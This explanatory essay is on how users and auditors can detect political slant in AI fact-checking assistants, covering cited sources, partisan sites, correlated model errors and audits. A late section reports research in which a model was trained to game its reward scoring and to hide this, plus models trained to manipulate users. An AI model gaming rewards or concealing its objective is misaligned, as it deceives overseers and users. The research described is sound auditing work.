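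The researchers tried two ways of getting the models to identify their false answers. First, they asked a model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. The larger model's confessions were informative but included more false alarms, while the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Second, they showed the model its answer as if a different model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as giving the answer to an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini.

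Users can copy the second method by pasting a verdict into a new chat, saying it came from another assistant, and asking for a fact-check. This could expose a false statement that the model can correct. It is less likely to reveal a slant in what the model treats as true, because the verdict would be checked against the same assumptions. It would also miss a caveat that only one party's politicians receive if the verdict is otherwise accurate, because the model would have no matching verdict on the other party for comparison.

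## What do the cited sources reveal about slant?

An assistant that searches the web usually gives links with its answer, and a user can check those without relying on anything it says about itself. Suppose it calls the mayor's claim about burglaries false and links to a news article. The user can then ask four questions:

1. Does the page exist? One click settles this.
2. Does it support the sentence? Searching the page for "burglaries" usually takes less than a minute, unless the article is very long or behind a paywall.
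3. Who publishes it? The site's "about" page may give the answer in a minute, but some publishers hide who funds them. Leaving the answer to read about the source elsewhere may work better.
4. What did the assistant leave out? No link can show this. The user has to look for the police figures, and for other coverage that the answer could have cited.

Dead links and misquotations are usually ordinary errors, and they suggest a slant only if they keep hurting the same side. Which publishers the fact-checker cites and what it leaves out reveal more about slant, but they take longer to check.

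AI assistants fairly often cite pages that don't support their statements. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They split the answers into single factual statements and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. It found support for 74% of Qwen Chat's statements, 83% of GPT-4o's, 85% of GPT-5's and 86% of Perplexity's. These figures may be a little low, because the model saw only the five most relevant short passages and could have missed support elsewhere. Huo mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which the cited sources didn't support about one claim in nine.

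At GPT-5's rate, an answer with 20 factual statements would contain about three that its sources didn't support. GPT-5 also cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, so hardly anyone would check them all. A reader with one minute should check the sentence that the verdict depends on.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Checking the publisher is harder when a political group has built a site to look like a local newspaper. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources, published an audit of this problem in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% linked to at least one of these sites, and only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of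 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so smaller differences, such as the one between ChatGPT and Claude (50%), could easily be due to chance.

Readers may learn very little from a site's name. The Alaska Independent, which registered its web address in May 2026, belongs to American Independent Media. The Republican-aligned group One Nation runs The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet with no connection to The Alaska Independent, reported who ran both sites. Someone who saw only the names in a chatbot's answer could have confused any of the three with another.

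NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its prompts also involved particular partisan sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions could be much lower than 48.2%. And the audit counted citations rather than errors, though a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record accurately.

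The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. That gap could reflect a left-wing slant or just the number of articles available, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often. If they published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning sites, the chatbots cited each side's articles at about the same rate. If they published six times as many, the chatbots were about twice as likely to cite any given right-leaning article as a left-leaning one.

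A single person can also get a site cited in many AI answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Ben Torres Ezrick controls the site, which he built with AI to influence answers about the election. Claude initially used established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief. A user who checked Claude's sources only in the first round would have missed this change.

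Candidates have also found it easy to change what chatbots say about them. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, who published a question-and-answer page on his campaign site. Chatbots then began to connect his personal history with his policy goals. This may have made their answers more informative, but they could have described a rival without such a page in less detail.

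### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better in NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign propaganda, which Huo reported in August 2026. The test used 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025. Researchers asked six chatbots a neutral question about each story, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, for example, all six pointed out the false premise.

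To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted how often each failed to challenge a story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often even by this lenient standard, although an answer that repeated a story and expressed doubts later didn't count as a complete failure either. Meta AI, for example, attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point and put its doubts in the sixth paragraph. Le Point had never published the story, which came from a fake video imitating the magazine. A reader could have discovered this by looking for the original article.

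The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Citing these outlets doesn't show that a chatbot accepted the story, because a good debunking may link to where the story started. Claude, though, cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

These results are compatible with the election audit because NPR scored whether answers were correct, while NewsGuard's audit scored which sites the answers cited. A chatbot may also find several reliable reports about a bombed monastery but little about a state legislature race besides a partisan site's article. Huo cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

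New stories are a particular risk because the first pages about them may all repeat the same falsehood. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

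### A slant that nobody chose

The supply of documents can tilt an assistant's answers even if neither its developer nor any outside group is trying to. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, suspect that this happened in Japan. In the week before the February 2026 election, they sent 36,300 requests to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each request described an imaginary voter and asked which of 11 parties to support. Most also gave the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues.

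When the voter gave no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party at most 7.3% of the time. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, that rate rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models converged on the Communists when the voter held left-leaning opinions, even though two smaller parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and on other issues such as nuclear power.

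Models from three companies behaved this way, so one company's politics can't explain it. Miyazaki and Hall point to the sources instead. The Communist Party's website is fully open to AI systems and includes a party newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, that looks much like an ordinary news site. The models often classified it as news. Japan's major newspapers have put up barriers to stop AI companies' software from collecting their articles. They have legitimate copyright reasons, but the barriers may make assistants rely more on political parties' own publications.

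This explanation is plausible, but the researchers can't confirm it. They tested Grok with and without searches of X, and later with and without web search, but they never blocked the party's site or gave the models access to the closed newspapers. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. But the two versions of Grok relied mainly on newspapers and still showed the largest shifts towards the Communists, which is evidence against the explanation. The models may also have learned during training to associate opposition to the amendment more strongly with the Communists than with the smaller parties.

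A user would have struggled to notice this tilt, whatever its cause. A left-wing voter who got a recommendation for one left-wing party would have had no obvious reason to ask why it wasn't for another.

In Iceland, the cited sources leaned the other way. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a public information service before the country's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A Google Gemini model searched the web to answer 287 questions. The researchers then used a national survey to determine whether each cited news outlet's audience was mainly left-leaning or right-leaning.

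Of the 153 citations that could be matched with the survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, though an audience's politics is only a rough guide to an article's slant. Strikingly, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers about a national referendum.

The service's operators had tried to prevent poor source choices by instructing the model, in its system prompt, to prefer reputable sources and avoid partisan sites and opinion columns. They also included a list of trusted websites, but this raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%, so the operators didn't have much control over what the model cited.

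Reviewers with a background in European affairs objected to at least one source in 35% of the 187 web-search answers they checked. They usually called the source untrustworthy, most often because it came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. Answers with such sources addressed the question about as often as the others, and the difference in how well they read could have been due to chance, so readers could not reliably detect these sources from the quality of the writing.

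In the United States, an assistant's list of sources can lean left because the assistant has found the right fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues looked at what GPT models with web search cited when checking claims PolitiFact had already investigated. The models cited fact-checking sites more than any other kind of source. PolitiFact was the most prominent, with a top reliability score of 100 and a political score slightly left of centre. Leaving PolitiFact out to make the list look more balanced would have been strange for those claims.

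### How a model chooses between sources

A model's answers depend on which documents it relies on and cites, as well as which are available. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 models responded when two sources disagreed. They gave each model two tables that differed on one fact about a fictional person, place or organisation, then measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources' names. If a model gave an answer a 50% chance without names and 65% when a government agency supported it and a social media user supported the alternative, the agency's advantage would be 15 percentage points.

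Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. The researchers invented the newspapers, combining names such as "The Herald" with a fictional town, so the models could judge them only by their names. Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject. If commercial assistants have similar preferences, a partisan site could gain credibility just by calling itself The Alaska Independent.

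Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the researchers included a social media user's table twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government agency's table. When they put two users' names above a single table, the models still favoured the agency. A political network could exploit this by publishing the same story on many sites. Users should treat five links to copies of one article as one source.

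These models had to choose an answer without first reasoning through the conflict, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer assistants may be harder to fool, but they still have preferences. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same search results for five questions about the 2026 midterms. Each question had ten results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article promoting a false claim or conspiracy theory.

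Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer by taking the number from right-leaning publishers, subtracting the number from left-leaning ones, and dividing by the number of sources. Choosing at random from a balanced set would give an average of about zero. The models' averages ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose first three sources included, on average, about one more from the left than from the right.

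This is better evidence of slant than a lopsided list from the open web, because the publishers were politically balanced and right-leaning articles were equally available. However, the list may be lopsided because the left-leaning articles answered these five questions better.

The list also depended on the information the model had about the user. Hagar added one-sentence memories, like those an assistant might save from earlier conversations. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every five answers. The leftward shift for a Democrat was smaller and could have been due to chance.

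Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. It raised the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial articles from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's models never cited them. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, but a suspicious user could end up with more dubious links than others asking the same question. It therefore makes sense to turn memory off before checking a source list for slant.

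A user's beliefs may matter less when they appear only in the question. Vykopal and colleagues worded some requests as if the user wanted to check a claim and others as if the user already believed it. The table shows the share of cited sources with low credibility ratings.

| Assistant | User wants to check the claim | User believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
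| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% |

All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers left out unrated sites, which probably excluded many new ones, so this method could miss a partisan site that appeared a few months before an election. A small share of sources can also affect many users, as about 15% of GPT-5's conversations included at least one disinformation site.

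### Friendly and hostile sources

Readers respond to a source's politics as well as its evidence. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 people in the United States false political stories, followed by an AI's verdict. Some stories suited the reader's politics and others didn't. Each verdict cited a source from the reader's side, the other side or a third party.

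Citing a source from the reader's own political side didn't always make a correction more effective, but it did when the false story also suited that side. For example, a conservative who read a false story that made Republicans look good would be more likely to accept a correction that cited a conservative source.

*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found a related pattern with openly partisan fact-checkers. Liberal fact-checkers were particularly effective at correcting conservatives' belief in false stories that favoured liberals. In both studies, people responded well to a source that rejected a story helpful to its own side.

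It can be sensible to give more weight to an outlet's verdict when it goes against the outlet's own slant. Suppose a conservative outlet rejects as false 40% of false pro-Republican claims and 2% of true ones, while a liberal outlet rejects 90% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. A reader who initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false should put the chance that it is false at 95% if the conservative outlet rejects it, and at 75% if the liberal outlet does.

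But a friendly source can also make a bad verdict more convincing. A slanted fact-checker could cite the one conservative columnist who agrees with it and leave out ten who don't. Readers would need to check whether the columnist had evidence. Knowing a source's politics doesn't settle this, even when coloured badges make the politics easy to see, as in He and colleagues' experiments.

### When a one-sided source list is evidence

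Users have to compare a source list with what the assistant could have cited. Suppose an answer gives five links, all to left-leaning outlets. If half the relevant articles came from such outlets and the assistant chose at random, this would happen only about 3% of the time. If 80% of the articles came from them, it would happen about 33% of the time, and the list would be very weak evidence of slant.

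Users can get a rough idea of which sources were available by searching for the claim themselves and noting who did original reporting on it. If a left-leaning newspaper obtained the documents and everyone else quoted its story, the newspaper belongs at the top of the list of citations. The same is true of a conservative magazine that broke a story about a Democrat. Local outlets, official records and fact-checkers may also dominate a list because the original information came from them.

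Slant is a more likely explanation if an assistant repeatedly leaves out relevant reporting of similar quality from one side. It is stronger evidence of slant if the assistant applies different standards to each side, such as citing police records to confirm a Democratic mayor's true claim but relying on a hostile opinion column to reject a Republican mayor's equally accurate one. A user should look for this across several matched claims, because a single bad source could be an accident of that day's search results.

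A slanted list of sources doesn't necessarily lead to a slanted verdict. In the earlier experiment with HerO, instructions that greatly changed which documents the system found barely changed how often it gave each verdict. And an assistant could cite five outlets from each side but accept weak evidence from only one side. If a list looks suspicious, users can open the best source it left out and check whether the verdict still holds.

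## Does checking with several sources expose a slant?

Reading an assistant's sources takes effort, so many users will find it easier to ask a second assistant the same question. If ChatGPT and Claude both call the mayor's claim about burglaries false, most people would feel surer than if they had asked only one. How much surer they should feel depends on whether the second assistant could have been right when the first was wrong. Triangulation means comparing an answer with other sources that could have erred independently. Two assistants that learned from much the same text and search much the same web may make the same errors.

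### When another voice adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject the novice can't judge. The novice can consider five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

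Some of this evidence is less useful with AI. Goldman allows that an expert who answers objections quickly and smoothly may know the subject better, but warns that skilled debaters can do the same. A language model answers quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right. An expert's interests are more useful evidence for a novice. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing who owns an assistant doesn't show whether the owner's interests affect its verdicts.

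Asking several assistants amounts to counting experts, and Goldman is wary of that. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them agreeing gives a novice no more reason to believe a claim than the guru's word alone. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people doesn't make it more credible if they all got it from the same place.

By Bayes' rule, once the novice has taken the first expert's opinion into account, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability of that agreement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This can happen even if the second expert doesn't follow the first blindly. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true and false claims.

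Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if people follow a guru because they have often seen the guru proved right. The number of followers is then some evidence that the guru is reliable, but the followers still haven't checked the claim themselves. For a second expert to count as a check, Goldman requires that the expert either reached the conclusion by a separate route or examined the first expert's reasons and was capable of rejecting them.

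### How many opinions are five assistants worth?

Real assistants are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. A formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits to the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of assistants and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging *n* estimates with unrelated errors divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the errors are correlated, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the group is equivalent to only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent assistants. Five assistants with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more assistants with the same correlation helps very little, because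 the total cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 in this case.

The formula describes errors that vary from claim to claim. A slant that all the assistants share doesn't average out. If each one puts the chance that side A's claims are true ten points too low, the average is also ten points too low, whether there are five assistants or five hundred. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when up to 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. In three of its four comparisons, combining the models reduced their bias by 4% or less, whereas unrelated biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

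Other researchers have measured *r* on several tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli's nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task much like deciding whether evidence supports a claim. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

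| Task | Opinions | Error correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Choosing answers: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Even so, the usual correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on about a third of the items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges as accurate as these models would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

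Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Hossain and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that the most capable models' errors were about as similar across companies as within one.

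Fact-checking itself gives similar results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the same evidence about 300 real claims. A Qwen model and a Gemma model, from different developers, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Most of the Qwen model's mistakes were verdicts of "not enough information", so the two models seem to have shared caution more than false beliefs. That caution could still produce a slant if one side's claims tended to have weaker evidence.

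### What agreement can and can't show

Agreement between assistants still lowers the risk of error. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of their true-or-false verdicts wrong. If their errors were unrelated, a verdict they agreed on would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong 6.6% of the time. The second assistant would then remove about a third of the risk, though a user might expect it to remove nearly all.

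If assistants share a slant, the errors that remain after checking with several of them are more lopsided. Suppose the slant makes every assistant wrongly reject the same 10% of side A's true claims, and each also rejects 5% of all other true claims at random.

| | A's true claims rejected | B's true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| By one assistant | 14.5% | 5% |
| By both assistants | 10.2% | 0.25% |

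A user who rejects a claim only when both assistants reject it will make fewer mistakes, because this check removes the random errors. But it keeps the slant, so nearly all the remaining mistakes will hurt side A.

A second assistant is most useful for exposing a slant that only the first one has. In May 2025, someone who asked another chatbot the same questions they had asked Grok would have seen at once that "white genocide" didn't belong in the answers. But if most leading models lean the same way, as the American audits of their opinions suggest, a second one may only repeat the first one's slant. Frequent disagreement, like that between Grok and Perplexity, isn't proof of a slant either, because ordinary errors could explain much of it.

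Users can get more from a second assistant by asking for a figure instead of a verdict. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that a panel of models can identify right answers well when the models' errors are unrelated, because the wrong answers then tend to differ while the right ones match. If the only options are "true" and "false", two assistants that are both wrong will give the same answer. If they separately report 1,800 burglaries, they are much less likely to have agreed by chance, though they may have taken the number from the same page.

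A majority vote among models may be no more accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. A user who gets two different answers also needs evidence from outside the models to tell which is right.

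### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers often get that evidence by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles on bullying from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. Seven historians took the College article's references as a sign of quality.

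In another task, participants had to find out who was behind a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. The site belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which called itself a nonprofit research organisation but was created by a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels. The fact-checkers took 51 seconds on average to find the institute, the historians 3 minutes 40 seconds and the students more than five minutes. All the fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, compared with six historians and 40% of students.

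The second task is better evidence about detecting an agenda, because who runs a site is a matter of record. In the first task, the fact-checkers relied partly on Wikipedia and on groups such as the Southern Poverty Law Center, which conservatives may consider partisan. Lateral reading can replace a page's slant with that of whoever describes the page, so readers need to look for facts the describer can document, such as funding.

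People can learn the method fairly quickly. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained teachers in an urban school district to give their classes six lessons over three months. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that about 500 high school students took part, half of them in ordinary classes. Students who had the lessons doubled their earlier scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned half the possible points. The test didn't involve AI answers, though the same habit should help with partisan sites posing as local newspapers.

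### When searching makes people more wrong

Checking other sources can also strengthen belief in false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search online. Six professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false. In the first experiment, searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article.

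In the second, participants judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false". The effect was about as large three to six months after the article was published, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't choose who saw which results, but the search terms suggest how it happens. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article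 warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while those with "famine" alone never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds other people repeating the story, as in Goldman's example of the rumour.

Searching usually raised belief in true articles too. The change in discernment, which is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones, ranged from about −5 to +4 points across the five experiments. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe things in general, without reliably helping them tell true from false.

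These results are compatible with the Stanford study, because its fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page, while many of Aslett and colleagues' participants searched using the story's own wording. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* supports this distinction. In its experiments, giving people information about an article's source improved their judgement, but encouraging them to search raised their belief in both true and false news. Users who paste a post into two assistants may send both to the same unreliable pages. They would do better to describe the claim in neutral words and ask who first reported it.

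### One statistic, four checks

Suppose a Republican candidate says that a state has lost 20,000 factory jobs since its Democratic governor took office. A reader who thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false checks it with two assistants from different developers, with a conservative fact-checker, and against the official employment table.

The assistants are the pair described above, each wrong 10% of the time with an error correlation of 0.56. The fact-checker is like the conservative outlet in the previous section, which rejects 40% of false pro-Republican claims and 2% of true ones. Assume it calls the rest true. Assume also that its errors are unrelated to the assistants', since that is the reason for choosing a fact-checker from another political tradition. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the table is wrong or that the reader misreads it.

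| What the reader has found | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One assistant says "false" | 10% |
| Both assistants say "false" | 7% |
| The conservative fact-checker says "false" too | 0.4% |
| The conservative fact-checker says "true" instead | 10% |
| It says "true", and the table shows a loss of 20,000 | 92% |

The second assistant barely changes the reader's mind. The fact-checker's verdict changes the reader's mind a lot when it rejects a claim that would help the fact-checker's own side, but very little when it accepts one. If the two assistants had disagreed, the reader would have been back at 50%, knowing that one of them was wrong but not which.

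The table is better evidence than all three opinions, and it can also help explain why they disagree. Suppose it shows 500,000 factory jobs in the month the governor took office and 480,000 now, while both assistants reported a loss of only 4,000. Both link to the same newspaper article, so their agreement counts as only one source. The article compared the average for the governor's first year with last year's average. Its figure and the table's are both accurate, but only the table's covers the whole period since the governor took office.

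This exposes an error that comparing the assistants with each other would have missed, but it doesn't yet show a slant. To test for one, the reader could ask both assistants about a Republican governor whose record gives a similar choice of figures. If they switch to monthly figures and report the larger loss, they are applying different standards to the two parties. If they use annual averages again, they probably use them regardless of party.

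Primary documents are better evidence than further opinions because the opinions are supposed to be based on them. Once the reader has seen the table, a fifth assistant's answer adds little, whether the assistant has read the table correctly or not read it at all. Tables have faults too, since agencies revise figures, change definitions and can come under political pressure. But these faults usually have different causes from a language model's errors, and agencies often document revisions and changes of definition in public notes.

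A table can't settle every dispute. If the candidate says the governor's taxes caused the loss, the reader needs experts again, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably choose between them. Goldman is more hopeful about track records, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. For example, anyone in the right place can check an expert's prediction of an eclipse. A reader can likewise save an assistant's verdict that a new tax won't cut factory jobs, along with its verdicts on the other party's predictions, and compare them with the official figures when they come out.

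## What can outside auditors and developers' disclosures show that users cannot see?

Users can catch a misleading figure by checking it against an official table, but a slant may appear only on certain topics, for certain users or on certain days, so even careful tests can miss it. If a checker is slanted on two topics out of 100, someone who tests 20 topics at random and never misreads a result will miss both slanted ones about 64% of the time. Someone who tests once a month will miss a slant that lasts a week about three times in four.

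Some slants are so narrow that users' own tests can miss them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise the leaders of restrictive countries. In an example from WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. An American who tested Claude by swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" would have missed this. The example doesn't show that Claude's fact-checks have the same slant, because writing a pamphlet is a different task from judging a claim.

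Auditors can also test how an AI fact-checker answers other people. A user can type "I'm a Republican" but can't use a Republican's two years of saved conversations, which is why the Princeton researchers recruited 160 real ChatGPT users.

Changes over time are the hardest to check, because nobody can put new questions to a version that the company has withdrawn. In an analysis cited by Brookings, the New York Times put the same political questions to the versions of Grok released in May and July 2025. The July version's answers were further to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Someone who had used only that version would have had no earlier answers to compare them with.

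### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use during training. For example, it learned that the scoring supposedly favoured chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this.

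Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, much as an ordinary user does, and did not find it. The successful teams could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, which users of a commercial assistant cannot do.

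One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need the weights, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. *AuditBench* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which an AI agent used different tools to investigate 56 models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers to questions. The most effective of these used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. An outsider with ordinary access may therefore find more than Marks and colleagues' fourth team did, if the outsider can ask enough different questions.

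The behaviour the researchers had planted was also easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against detection made it harder to find. A developer who wanted to conceal a political agenda could choose the method that is harder to detect, so a clean audit is weaker evidence that a model has no agenda if its developer was determined to hide one.

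### Why most alarms can be false

Auditors who collect thousands of answers need software to sort them, and even a good detector makes many mistakes when slanted answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a checker's answers are slanted. A detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers:

- 100 are slanted, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not slanted, and the detector flags 495 of them.

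Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, so an auditor who published the flagged answers as examples of slant would be wrong about most of them.

Real detectors have done worse. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) made small models manipulate users in ten ways, one of them political, and had ten larger models judge which responses were manipulative. When the prompt described the kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The next table shows how three of the judges did with only a general description of manipulation. The last column applies their error rates to a checker that slants 1% of its answers.

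| Judge | Manipulative responses missed | False alarms | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

Models built to reason at length had no consistent advantage. All these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be better. But the researchers made the manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies, so a subtle slant would probably be harder to detect.

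When GPT-4.1 was used to detect excessive caution, it detected 99% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 24%. Srivastav and colleagues report that only 2% of its flags would be right if 5% of responses were manipulative, but their formula gives about 18%, so most flags would still be wrong. The 2% figure would be correct if 0.5% of responses were manipulative.

One way auditors can get around this problem is to concentrate on topics where they suspect a slant. If half the answers on a topic were slanted, the detector in the first example would be right about 95% of the time instead of 15%.

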